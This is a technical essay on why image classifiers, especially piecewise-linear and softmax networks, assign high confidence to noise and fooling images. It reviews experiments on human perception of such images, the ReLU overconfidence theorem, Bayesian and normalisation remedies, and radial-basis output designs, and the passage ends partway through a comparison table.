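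The network in the sigmoid row used separate sigmoids, so it only had to keep all ten logits below zero to pass the test. It failed on 68 per cent of the noise, which means the softmax accounts for some of the confident answers but not most of them.

The false positives on noise were also concentrated in a few classes. On MNIST, 45.3 per cent of the maxout network's false positives were labelled 5 and none were labelled 8. On CIFAR-10, 49.7 per cent were labelled frog, and none were labelled airplane, automobile, horse, ship or truck.

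### How far the noise is from a digit

The length (or norm) of a picture is the square root of the sum of its squared pixels. In Goodfellow and colleagues' noise, a squared pixel averages 1, so a picture with 784 pixels has a length of about √784, or 28. MNIST's pixels run from 0 to 1, with a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a squared pixel averages 0.13² + 0.31², or about 0.11, and a digit has a length of roughly 9.4.

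As a vector, the noise is thus three times as long as a digit. Half its pixels are negative and another 16 per cent are above 1, values that a scanner cannot produce.

For softmax regression, one can estimate the effect of input length. If the offsets are small, dividing the input by three divides every difference between logits by three. A confidence of 70.8 per cent, the average in the table, corresponds to a top logit about 3.1 above nine equal others. Reducing that gap to about 1.03 lowers the confidence to 24 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the other nine logits wouldn't be equal on real noise, but much of the 59.8 per cent could well disappear if the noise vectors were the same length as a digit's. Goodfellow and colleagues don't report that test.

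The CIFAR-10 result is less open to this objection. Preprocessing had given those photographs a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 and, presumably, a mean near zero, so negative values would have been common in them. The noise had a standard deviation only about twice as large, yet the network still made errors on 93.4 per cent of the noise images.

Noise with a large norm is also an easy test for the RBF network because it lies far from the network's centres. A typical noise image is about √(784 + 88), or 29.5, from a digit, while a blank image, also meaningless by any ordinary standard, is only about 9.4 away. Zero errors on the noise therefore do not show what the network outputs for meaningless images much nearer to its centres.

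The 0.5 threshold also makes it impossible to tell how low the RBF network's confidence on noise was. A noise picture with a confidence of 0.49 counts as a success, and because the network made no errors, there is no average confidence to examine. Its average on real test digits was only 60.6 per cent, so it needed a much smaller drop than the maxout network to get below the threshold. Still, none of the 10,000 noise samples produced a confidence above 0.5, so the true rate for this network on this noise is probably below 0.03 per cent.

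For softmax regression, too, the table leaves a wide range: average confidence over all the noise pictures could be anywhere from 46 to 62 per cent, because the 40.2 per cent of pictures below the threshold could have had any confidence from 0.1 to 0.5. For the maxout network with a softmax, the range is only 91.4 to 92.1 per cent, because so few pictures fell below the threshold.

### Averages without a threshold

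Hendrycks and Gimpel directly reported the mean confidence over all their Gaussian noise images, which was 91 per cent. Their MNIST classifier was a fully connected network with three layers of 256 units and GELU activations, a smooth variant of the ReLU. The mean is very close to the maxout network's figure, but they describe the noise only as "random normal noise", and if its scale was different, the agreement is partly luck. A mean of 91 per cent requires at least 82 per cent of the images to have confidence above 0.5, since confidence can't exceed 1 and the remaining images have at most 0.5.

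They also tried uniform noise, presumably with values from 0 to 1, which makes each image a possible picture with a length of about 16. The mean confidence was lower, at 83 per cent, but that still means at least about two thirds of the images scored above 50 per cent, which impossible pixel values can't explain.

Uniform noise was nonetheless easy to detect, with an AUROC of 99 per cent, against 90 for Gaussian noise.

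These averages depend heavily on the network. In the first version of the paper, from October 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that a CIFAR-10 classifier had a mean confidence of 98 per cent on Gaussian noise, with an AUROC of 84. In the later version, the mean confidence was 77 per cent and the AUROC was 97. Between the two versions, they widened the network and trained it for 50 passes through the data instead of 31. Its error on real photographs fell only slightly, from 5.8 to 5.0 per cent. Networks with similar accuracy can evidently have quite different confidence on noise, perhaps because nothing in the training data determines what their output on noise should be.

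The two versions describe the MNIST network in the same way, but its mean confidence on uniform noise was 88 per cent in the first and 83 per cent in the second, perhaps because the network was retrained.

### Whether a search is necessary

Goodfellow and colleagues call the evolutionary search "overkill", or perhaps necessary only for ImageNet. They also attribute the regular patterns in the pictures to the encoding, and deny that such patterns are especially effective at causing false positives.

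On MNIST, plain noise was enough to make a classifier name some digit with confidence. Nguyen and colleagues used a direct encoding to produce images that look like static, and these reached 99.99 per cent confidence.

Getting a chosen class is harder, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, because plain noise never came out as an 8 or an airplane. Their method draws a noise picture x and adds a small step in the direction that raises the probability of the chosen class i:

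x + ε ∇ₓ p(y = i | x)

If the result doesn't reach 50 per cent confidence, one draws new noise and tries again. On CIFAR-10, a single step succeeded 75.3 per cent of the time, averaged over the ten classes. It always worked for frogs and trucks, though the network had never classified plain noise as a truck. Airplanes were the hardest, with a success rate of 24.7 per cent, or about four attempts per success.

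The single step takes far less computation than evolution, but it requires the network's gradient, whereas evolution needs only the output probabilities. The single step also has a lower target, 50 per cent confidence rather than 99.99 per cent.

The question remains open for ImageNet, because neither paper reports how an ImageNet network responds to plain noise. The direct encoding gives a hint, since it started from noise and replaced an image only with a higher-scoring one. For half the classes, the starting noise therefore can't have scored above the final median of about 22 per cent. The network could still assign static to one or two default classes with high confidence, as happened with frogs.

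Some kind of search seems necessary to reach most of the thousand classes, but it doesn't have to use the pattern encoding, since gradient ascent on the pixels also reached 99.99 per cent confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues expected their single step to work less well with more classes, because a step towards one class can also raise the score of another.

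## Whether people see nothing in these images: experiments from 2019 on

An image only counts as rubbish if people see none of the trained classes in it. Nguyen and colleagues described their fooling images as unrecognisable. Zhou and Firestone (2019) point out in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that hardly anyone had tested such claims on people. They ran eight experiments online, most with 200 people each. In nearly all of them, they told participants that a machine had named a familiar object in each picture, and asked them to guess the machine's answer.

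Four of the experiments used 48 of the evolved patterns, such as a round golden blob that AlexNet labels "bagel". In the simplest task, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 pictures. A random label can be easy to rule out, since colour alone favours "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. Zhou and Firestone therefore also tried AlexNet's second choice as the alternative ("pretzel", for the blob), and then offered all 48 labels at once. One version of the 48-label task did not mention the machine and asked only "What is this?"

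The last column of the table gives the share of participants who, by Zhou and Firestone's count, agreed with the network more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated the average agreement from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

| Task | Average agreement | Expected from guessing | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 98% |
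| Network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 91% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% | 88% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 90% |
| Eight static-like pictures, find the one that matches a label | 29.0% | 12.5% | 81% |

The last column makes the agreement look much stronger than it was. In the 48-label tasks, participants counted as above chance if they matched the network on at least two of the 48 pictures, and half of those with exactly one match also counted. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 real participants matched the network on half the pictures.

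Still, 10 per cent is nearly five times the guessing rate, which is too much to put down to luck with this many people. Dujmović and colleagues trace it to two groups of pictures. A very small group plainly show what the label names, such as one that simply looks like a chain-link fence. The others share some feature with their label, though often with other labels too, such as the repeated rectangles in the "computer keyboard". On 21 of the 48 pictures, agreement was at or below chance. (By the count of Zhou and Firestone it was only about ten, presumably because Dujmović and colleagues required a statistically significant excess.)

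The averages also show that people were mostly not recognising objects. Suppose a participant either sees the object in a picture or guesses evenly among the n labels on offer. If s is the share of pictures in which the participant sees the object, the expected agreement is

s + (1 − s)/n

With two labels, an agreement of 74.2 per cent gives s = 0.48. With 48 labels, an agreement of 10.1 per cent gives s = 0.08. The two values should be about the same, because both tasks use the same pictures. A better explanation is that people ruled out labels that clearly didn't fit, which helps much more when there is one rival label than when there are 47.

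### Changing the labels and the pictures

Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation by making the alternative labels harder to rule out. For each of ten of the 48 pictures, they offered people the network's label and three alternatives. One picture, which the network labels "volcano", contains a fluorescent orange curve. Its alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also have a glowing orange curve. With alternatives of this kind, people chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, they chose it 49.8 per cent of the time.

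The researchers picked the rival labels by eye to make the task hard, so the 28.5 per cent isn't a fair estimate of agreement in general. But the network could also choose from all of these labels, along with the rest of ImageNet's thousand, and it still gave "volcano" more than 99 per cent. If the image were a photograph of a real volcano, it's hard to see how any choice of rival labels could reduce people's accuracy to chance.

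The results also depended on which pictures people saw. Nguyen and colleagues had evolved five pictures for each class, and Dujmović and colleagues asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the named object. New participants then labelled one set or the other, choosing between the network's label and randomly selected alternatives. They agreed with the network well above chance on the most similar pictures and significantly below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both sets.

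A further experiment used 20 evolved pictures that at least nine out of ten different networks labelled the same way. If such pictures contain features that any good recogniser would use, people should agree with the networks more often. People chose the networks' label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were based on what other people had said they saw. This choice of alternatives lowered agreement, as did one researcher's earlier removal of any pictures that really depicted the class. Even so, two networks agreed on a label more than 90 per cent of the time, while a network and a person agreed only about 10 per cent of the time.

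### Static on its own

The evolved patterns have lines, colours and shapes that people can use as clues. For static-like pictures, Zhou and Firestone reversed the task. They showed participants eight such pictures at once, with a label and five photographs of the named object (a robin, for example), and asked which picture matched best. On average, participants matched 2.3 of the eight, where guessing would give one. They matched each picture more often than chance, and their accuracy rose over the trials.

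However, these pictures may not be pure static. Zhou and Firestone mention that a viewer who looks very closely may notice a small object in each, often near the centre. The pictures also probably come from the few dozen ImageNet classes for which the direct encoding reached high confidence, since it failed on most of the thousand classes.

Dujmović and colleagues found two kinds of static on which people did no better than guessing. The first was the static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved against their digit reader. Given the ten digits to choose from, 198 participants agreed with the network at a rate indistinguishable from 10 per cent. (For the abstract strokes evolved against the same digit reader, agreement was slightly above chance, and for pictures evolved against an ImageNet network it was about 26 per cent.)

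The researchers made the other kind of image themselves, starting from random pixels and following the gradient until an ImageNet network assigned more than 99 per cent confidence to a chosen class. Participants had to say which of three such pictures contained the object, and were right about a third of the time. They did not identify any single picture significantly more often than chance. The contrast with the eight evolved pictures probably comes from the search method. Evolution finds changes that raise the score by trial and error and may produce a visible blob, while a gradient can spread tiny changes over the whole picture.

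Neither group showed people the plain noise that Goodfellow and colleagues used. People would probably not agree with a network more often on that noise than on the images the two groups tested, because nobody had adjusted it to fit a label.

### Looking like a bagel and looking to be one

Zhou and Firestone don't claim that their participants recognised the objects, and they doubt that people could name many of them without a list of labels. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, which looks like a dog but doesn't appear to be one. People can tell the difference, but a classifier with a fixed list of classes and a softmax can't express it. The participants couldn't express it either, because every task required them to pick a label or a picture, and none allowed "none of these", the correct answer for a rubbish input.

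If people choose the classifier's label no more often than chance, that is therefore good evidence that the picture is meaningless. Agreement above chance is only weak evidence that the picture is meaningful, because someone can guess "bagel" and still deny that the picture shows a bagel.

How wrong the network's answer is depends on the picture. The chain-link fence image isn't meaningless, and the network labelled it correctly. For the golden blob, "bagel" is a reasonable choice of best-fitting label, but the 99 per cent confidence is wrong. For the digit static and the gradient-made noise, people's choices don't support even the network's ranking of the labels.

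Zhou and Firestone also try to defend the classifiers' confidence. They suggest that treating the participants' choices as votes and putting them through a softmax could produce a very high confidence too. The result would not measure how sure any participant was, and it depends entirely on whether the votes are entered as counts or as fractions. In the static experiment, the matching picture got about 48 of 167 votes on average, which leaves about 17 for each of the other seven. A softmax gives the matching picture practically 100 per cent when applied to those counts, but 15 per cent when applied to the equivalent fractions, 0.29 and 0.10.

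### A few dozen pixels of a real photograph

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, started from real photographs and looked for the fewest pixels that a network could classify confidently. They masked the pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph one at a time, setting each to the average value, and always chose the pixel whose loss reduced the network's confidence the least. On average, between 2 and 3 per cent of the pixels, or about 25 out of 1,024, were enough to keep the confidence at 99 per cent.

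People struggled to recognise such pictures. Four participants each looked at 100 photographs that the networks had classified correctly. They got 19.2 per cent right with 5 per cent of the pixels left, 68.2 per cent with half left, and roughly 94 per cent on whole photographs. Guessing would have got 10 per cent right. The networks did about as well on 5 per cent of the pixels as on the whole photograph, and were slightly more confident. Four people is a very small sample, but the gap between them and the networks is very large.

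This is a problem for a definition of rubbish based on human judgement. A frog image reduced to 50 pixels is close to rubbish by that definition, yet the network correctly labels it "frog".

The search picks pixels to suit one network, much as evolution does with a fooling image, so the remaining pixels may not contain real evidence of a frog. A second network of the same design classified only 25.8 per cent of the reduced pictures correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for the network that had guided the search. To address this doubt, Carter and colleagues trained new networks on only the reduced pictures. They take the resulting accuracy of about 95 per cent on reduced test pictures as proof that the pixels carry real statistical information about the class.

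There seems to be a gap in this argument. The original network has access to the whole photograph while the search is discarding pixels, for test photographs too. Its answer could leave a trace in which pixels survive, and the new networks could learn to read that trace. Their control experiment avoids this problem. Networks trained on a random 5 per cent of the pixels got 50 to 54 per cent right, so 50 scattered pixels do carry a fair amount of information. (These networks had tens of thousands of practice pictures and the four people had none.)

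The information in these images may still be of a kind that people would not use to classify them. In ImageNet photographs of traffic lights, pixels from the sky were enough for a confident answer. Sky may well predict "traffic light" in ImageNet, but few people would accept it as a reason to report one. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people would use such features in their own categories even if they could recognise them.

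Better calibration helped only partly. Carter and colleagues divided each network's logits by a constant chosen to make the network's confidence on ordinary test photographs match its accuracy more closely. For one network, the pixels needed for 99 per cent confidence rose only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the picture. For another, only 23 of the 10,000 test photographs still reached 99 per cent confidence, and those needed 8.3 per cent of their pixels.

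### Noise with the features of a photograph

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, start from noise and adjust its pixels until a chosen layer of a network responds almost exactly as it does to a particular photograph. The method resembles Linden and Kindermann's inversion, but it matches the whole pattern of activity in a layer instead of just the output. Every later layer then responds in nearly the same way, so the network gives the resulting image the photograph's label. The term "metamer" comes from perception research, where it means a stimulus that differs physically from another but looks the same.

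In each experiment, about 20 people saw a picture and then chose one of 16 categories. Metamers made from early layers looked much like the original photograph. People recognised metamers less and less as the layers got later, and their accuracy was close to the guessing rate of 1 in 16 for the last layers of standard networks. Many of these late metamers looked like noise, and people's answers to them showed no detectable pattern.

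A fooling image only has to raise one class score, whereas a metamer made from a late layer matches a real photograph on all of that layer's features. Such a metamer therefore directly demonstrates feature collapse (different images producing the same features), which can mislead RBF units.

Much of the effect is specific to each network. Other networks usually failed to recognise metamers from a standard network's late layers, and across all the layers tested, the metamers that other networks recognised tended to be those that people recognised. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) builds on this by switching between several networks every few steps of the optimisation, which can produce natural-looking, recognisable pictures even from late layers. This seems to conflict somewhat with the 20 fooling images that nine networks labelled the same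 way but people did not. The difference may arise because matching a photograph on every feature of several networks is a much stricter requirement than getting the same label from them.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns to label pictures correctly after an attacker has altered them, made late metamers easier for people to recognise, but training with random alterations did not. Even after adversarial training, late metamers were harder to recognise than real photographs. Feather and colleagues note that choosing from 16 categories inflates people's scores.

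A person might have metamers that look like noise to everyone else. Nobody can check, because finding them requires access to the system's internals. Feather and colleagues doubt that every recognition system must have such metamers, since changing a network's training or design reduced them considerably.

### Comparisons from 2024 to 2026

More recent experiments with people have mostly used pictures that show something. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that people also often misclassify the altered CIFAR-10 photographs that fool networks. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated series of pictures that change gradually from one concept to another, and found that classifiers switch labels at a different point from people.

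*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers on generated images optimised to expose disagreements. Classifiers targeted by the optimisation agreed with people at about chance level. Those not targeted agreed with individual participants 67.3 per cent of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3 per cent of the time. People agreed too often for these images to be meaningless. Where a classifier disagrees with a label that nearly everyone chooses, it is making an ordinary error, as with the lion labelled as a library.

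## Why piecewise-linear networks grow more confident far from their data

A weighted sum of pixels can be as large for static as for a real 3, or larger, so it does not measure how much a picture resembles a digit. Goodfellow and colleagues blame this kind of linear response for their results on noise. A one-dimensional example shows how it leads to high confidence.

Suppose each input is one number, with one class clustered near −1 and the other near +1, and training has made the difference between the two logits equal to 2x. The softmax gives the positive class a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2x)). This is 0.88 at x = 1, among the positive examples, and 0.9975 at x = 3. At x = 10, far from any training example, it is within about two billionths of 1. Confidence keeps rising because the logit difference grows at the same rate beyond the clusters as it does between them.

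Many real networks are nearly linear. ReLU and maxout units are designed that way because it makes networks easier to train, and people tune sigmoid networks so that the units mostly stay on the straighter part of the curve. To see how linear a maxout network was, Goodfellow and colleagues added increasing multiples of one fixed pattern to a picture of a 4. The ten logits changed in visibly straight pieces. The network gave the right label only on a short stretch around the original, and its predictions became extreme as the picture became meaningless.

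"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also compares the mistakes of different classifiers on digits altered to fool the maxout network. When softmax regression, which is purely linear, and the maxout network were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. An RBF network and the maxout network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. The gap supports the linear explanation, but 54.3 per cent is a lot of agreement for a network that isn't linear. Some of the shared mistakes may come from digits that look alike.

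### Random noise in many dimensions

Ignoring offsets, the gap between the logits of classes i and j in a linear classifier is (w_i − w_j)·x. If x is noise whose pixels are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, each pixel adds an independent Gaussian term to the gap, and the variances of these terms add. The gap is therefore Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖w_i − w_j‖, the length of the difference between the weight vectors.

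With two classes and a weight-difference vector of length 4, the gap between the class scores has a standard deviation of 4 across noise pictures. A confidence of 90 per cent requires a gap of at least ln 9, or about 2.2, in either direction. That is 0.55 standard deviations, and about 58 per cent of noise pictures exceed it. The individual weight differences can be small. With 784 pixels, a difference of 1/7 at every pixel gives a length of 28/7, or 4. The same difference over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture gives a length of 7.9, and the share of noise pictures that reach 90 per cent confidence rises to 78 per cent.

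Halving the contrast in the MNIST-sized example lowers the standard deviation of the gap to 2 and the share of pictures above 90 per cent confidence to 27 per cent. Uniform noise between 0 and 1, which stays within the valid pixel range, is weaker still. Its standard deviation is only 0.29 per pixel, and its random variation alone would push about 6 per cent of pictures past 90 per cent confidence. But this noise also has an average, a flat grey picture, which adds the same amount to the gap every time. If the classifier's weights favour one class on flat grey, it can give that label to most of the noise pictures.

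Goodfellow and colleagues use the same arithmetic to explain adversarial examples. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.25 in the direction that helps one class shifts the gap by 0.25 × 784/7, or 28. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and shift it by about 1, which is usually too little to overturn the label of a clear digit, because the correct class already has a lead. An image of pure static has no correct class, so a lead for any class produces a confident error.

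### The theorem for ReLU networks

A deep ReLU network has bends that a linear classifier lacks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that far enough out in any given direction, the network behaves like a linear classifier. Their theorem covers networks of fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with max or average pooling and either ReLUs or leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative values instead of setting them to zero.

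Within each linear region r of such a network, the logits are V_r x + a_r, where the matrix V_r has one row of weights per class. Suppose that no V_r has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 such that some class has a softmax probability of at least 1 − ε at αx. As α grows, that probability tends to 1. ("Almost every" leaves out a set of inputs with zero volume.)

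The proof follows the ray αx, which starts at the all-black picture and passes through x. While the same ReLUs stay on (above zero) and the rest stay off, every layer only multiplies and adds, so each on/off pattern corresponds to one linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so it has finitely many regions. Each region is the set of inputs that satisfy N linear inequalities, so it is convex, meaning the straight segment between any two of its points lies inside it.

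The ray can't leave a region and return to it, because the region is convex and would also contain the stretch in between. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually enter one that it never leaves.

In that last region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the row for class k. Let m be the class with the largest v_k·x. Its lead over another class l is

lead_l = α(v_m − v_l)·x + (a_m − a_l)

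and its softmax probability is

1 / (1 + sum over l of exp(−lead_l))

Every lead grows in proportion to α once α is large, so every exponential shrinks towards zero and the probability tends to 1.

This argument needs a single winner. Two different rows can tie only if x lies on one particular flat surface through the origin, which has no volume, and there are finitely many pairs of rows. Identical rows tie for every x, and the theorem's condition excludes them. (It excludes slightly more than necessary, since two losing classes could share a row without harm.)

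Hein and colleagues call the condition very weak, and for ordinary training that seems right. A ReLU network can break it by design, though. The function

max(0, x + 1) − 2 max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)

is a tent. It rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0, returns to 0 at x = 1 and is 0 everywhere else, much like the response of an RBF unit. If every logit is a sum of tents, the logits are constant far out and the confidence stops rising. But the three slopes have to cancel exactly. With 1.01 in place of the last coefficient, the logit creeps up by 0.01 per unit of distance, and against a rival fixed at 0 it reaches 99 per cent confidence at about x = 460. According to Hein and colleagues, nobody knows how to make training enforce the cancellation.

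Dividing all the logits by a constant after training doesn't help either, because the confidence still approaches the same limit, only more slowly. But the theorem doesn't determine which class gets the highest probability. In a network with an extra rubbish output, that class could be rubbish, which would be correct. If the rubbish output has a constant logit, it gets the highest probability only along rays on which all the digit logits eventually fall. Separate sigmoids likewise all approach zero only if every logit falls. Training on digits alone doesn't ensure that the logits fall.

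Hein and colleagues prove the opposite limit for Gaussian RBF networks, whose predictions become nearly uniform far from every centre.

### How far is far enough

Pixel values have a maximum, so no real picture can be arbitrarily far away. The ray through a picture leaves the valid range once the brightest pixel exceeds 1. In a uniform noise picture of 784 pixels, the brightest is typically about 0.999, which leaves almost no room to move outwards. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images.

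The theorem also doesn't specify how fast the confidence rises. For 99.9 per cent confidence with ten classes, the top logit must exceed the other nine, if they are equal, by about 9.1. If the offsets are equal, the required α is 9.1 divided by the difference in slope between the top logit and the others, and the theorem sets no minimum for that difference.

Hein and colleagues measured the distance by scaling up 10,000 uniform noise images until the classifier gave some class 99.9 per cent confidence. In a related test, they brought scaled noise back into the range from 0 to 1 and counted the images that the classifier assigned to a class with more than 95 per cent confidence. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

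| Training data | Median factor for 99.9% confidence | Pictures above 95% after return to valid range |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 98.7% |
| SVHN | 28.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 99.8% |

The last column shows that near-certainty doesn't require impossible pixel values. The pictures in it are still meaningless, but they are probably no longer ordinary noise. If Hein and colleagues clipped the CIFAR-10 pictures at a factor of 8.1, about 88 per cent of the colour values would have become fully bright, leaving mostly white pictures with dark specks.

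They also tested noise that was valid from the start. Half was uniform noise and half was training pictures with shuffled pixels, all blurred and then stretched to full contrast. The mean confidence was 46 per cent for the MNIST network, 72 for SVHN, 82.5 for CIFAR-10 and 61 for CIFAR-100. These figures are too high for meaningless pictures, but well below the theorem's limit. When a search could change each pixel by up to 0.3, the mean rose to 100 per cent on all four networks. So pictures that get near-certain answers lie close to ordinary noise, even where the noise itself gets only moderate confidence.

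The limit can also be very far away. For a second MNIST network, which Hein and colleagues had trained to give low confidence on noise, the median factor needed was about 3 × 10^15. The theorem holds for that network but has no practical consequence for any picture a screen could display.

*How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) partly answers how soon the straight stretch begins. Any ReLU network eventually becomes linear along a ray, and the paper proves that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent does so quickly once the input leaves the range of the training data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, caution that this proof relies on the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how very wide networks train. The proof therefore describes what training converges to, whereas the argument from regions applies to any weights. A network that becomes linear early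 may also have only a shallow slope along the ray.

### Large class regions

Nguyen and colleagues explain fooling images in terms of the boundaries between classes. A classifier that learns only the probability of each label given the picture divides the whole input space among its classes. In a high-dimensional space, the region for "bagel" can be far larger than the part of it that bagel photographs occupy. The classifier can assign high confidence to a picture deep inside that region even if the picture is far from any bagel photograph. They regard the linear explanation as confirming this account.

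The two explanations are compatible, but large regions alone don't produce high confidence. Suppose the gap in the one-dimensional example were 2 tanh(x), which levels off at 2, instead of 2x. The boundary would still be at 0 and each class would still cover half the line, but the confidence would never exceed 0.88. The size of a region explains why static gets a label, including in the sigmoid networks that Vasconcelos tested. The linear explanation also explains why confidence increases with distance from the boundary.

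Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a generative model, which also estimates how likely the picture itself is, might be harder to fool. The one-dimensional example shows what such an estimate would contribute. Let the classes be equally common Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −1 and +1. The correct log-odds are then

((x + 1)² − (x − 1)²) / 2 = 2x

which is exactly the gap the classifier used. If x = 10 has to come from one of these two classes, near-certainty is correct, because the value is some 485 million times likelier under the positive one. But it's extremely unlikely under both. The combined density at 10 is only about 2 × 10^−18 of the density at 1, and the softmax output contains no trace of that. Learning a reliable density for pictures is another matter: Hein and colleagues cite work in which generative models gave high densities to pictures from outside their training classes.

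### Averaging over the weights

The theorem concerns a network with one fixed set of weights. A Bayesian network instead averages its predictions over many plausible sets, which changes the limit. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse the two-class case with a Gaussian distribution over the weights. In one dimension, let the slope have mean 2 and standard deviation 1 instead of being exactly 2. A standard approximation then replaces the gap 2x with

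2x / √(1 + πx²/8)

When x is large, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to x, so their ratio levels off. The confidence is 0.84 at x = 1 and 0.94 at x = 3, and it never exceeds 0.96. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that deep ReLU networks also have such a ceiling, even when only the last layer's weights have a distribution. The ceiling depends on the spread of the weights, and in this example a standard deviation of 4 would lower it to 0.69.

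A confidence ceiling of 0.96 is still too high for an input unrelated to the data. The follow-up paper *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) traces the remaining problem to a variance that grows only with the square of the distance. Its method adds infinitely many ReLU features in a form that can be handled with little computation, which makes the variance grow with the cube. Replacing x² with x³ in the example lowers the confidence to 0.73 at x = 10 and 0.58 at x = 100, and it approaches 0.5 as x grows further.

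### Smooth units, normalisation and attention

Many newer networks use smooth units such as the GELU, so they are not piecewise linear. Far from zero, a GELU is almost identical to a ReLU, with an output close to zero for large negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. Rocha and colleagues still warn against assuming that results about ReLUs apply to other units. The GELU network they measured diverged on both sides, although the shape of a single GELU suggests that it should level off on one. This is probably because a network contains units facing in both directions.

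Normalisation can change the behaviour more fundamentally, depending on the type. At test time, batch normalisation applies a fixed scale and shift to each number, so the network stays piecewise linear and the theorem still covers it. Layer normalisation instead subtracts the mean of the current input's own numbers and divides by their standard deviation. If a network begins with a linear layer without offsets, followed by layer normalisation, the normalisation cancels the effect of multiplying the picture by α, so the confidence is the same along the entire ray.

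Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a more general result for infinitely wide networks that learn to predict a number. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for some training sets, but one such layer anywhere in the network keeps it bounded for every training set. Beyond the data, the outputs of their small ReLU networks continued in a straight line without the layer and levelled off with it.

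The guarantee depends on training as well as architecture. Ziomek and colleagues also show that a network with layer normalisation can fit the training data perfectly and still have unbounded outputs. They note that explosive growth may be rare in very high dimensions even without layer normalisation. Their argument uses training inputs that point in broadly similar directions, whereas most pairs of high-dimensional inputs are nearly at right angles. This may be less reassuring for raw pictures, because pixel values between 0 and 1 are never negative, so any two pictures with overlapping bright areas point in somewhat similar directions.

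Transformers, the design behind many current vision models, use layer normalisation throughout. They also use attention, which mixes information from different parts of the input in proportions that depend on the input, so the ReLU theorem does not cover them. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, find that where the normalisation sits matters. In the usual design, each block normalises a copy of its input and adds its result to the original, so an unusually large input can pass through every block unnormalised. A final normalisation just before the output does impose a limit. It keeps the length of the feature vector below

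(largest scale factor) × √d + (length of the offset vector)

where d is the number of features and the scale factors and offsets are learned constants. In their experiments, transformers had to continue polynomials from a few examples, and the predictions flattened out at fixed values when the targets became too large.

Such a limit keeps a classifier's logits finite but still allows near-certain answers. With 768 features, scale factors of 1 and no offsets, the feature vector can have a length of up to 27.7. If the readout weights of two classes differ by a vector of length 1, the classes' logits can differ by up to 27.7. A gap of 7 is enough for 99.9 per cent confidence between two classes.

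## Why a radial network can stay unsure, and when it does not

An RBF unit measures how far an input is from a stored centre. The network can turn these distances into probabilities in several ways, which give very different results far from the data. One of them makes a radial network as confident on static as a linear classifier.

In a simple example with two classes on a line, a radial network has one Gaussian unit centred at −1 for the negative class and another at +1 for the positive class. The input x = 10 is far from both centres, with squared distances of 11² = 121 and 9² = 81. With γ = 1, the units output exp(−121) and exp(−81), both below 10^−35.

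### Five designs for the same two distances

The simplest design uses each Gaussian unit as the output for its own class and treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question. At x = 10 both outputs are near zero, so the network assigns the input to neither class.

The Gaussian units can instead be hidden units that feed a linear readout and a softmax. If each logit is 4 times the output of its class's unit, with no offsets, then both logits are practically 0 at x = 10, and each class gets a probability of 0.5.

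If the negative class has an offset of 2 and the positive class has an offset of 0, only the offsets matter when both units output almost zero. The negative class then gets a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−2)), or 0.88, even though the input is closer to the positive centre. The output would be the same at x = 100 and x = −100.

A designer can also leave out the Gaussian and apply the softmax directly to the negative squared distances. The logits are then −121 and −81. The positive class's logit is higher by 40, so its probability is within about 4 × 10^−18 of 1.

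LeNet-5's loss includes an extra constant in the softmax sum to represent a rubbish class. Adding exp(−5), or about 0.0067, to the sum over negative squared distances shifts all but about 10^−33 of the probability to rubbish, because the positive class contributes only exp(−81).

| Design | Negative / positive at x = 1 | Negative / positive at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate Gaussian outputs | 0.02 / 1 | both below 10^−35 |
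| Gaussian units, readout without offsets, softmax | 0.02 / 0.98 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
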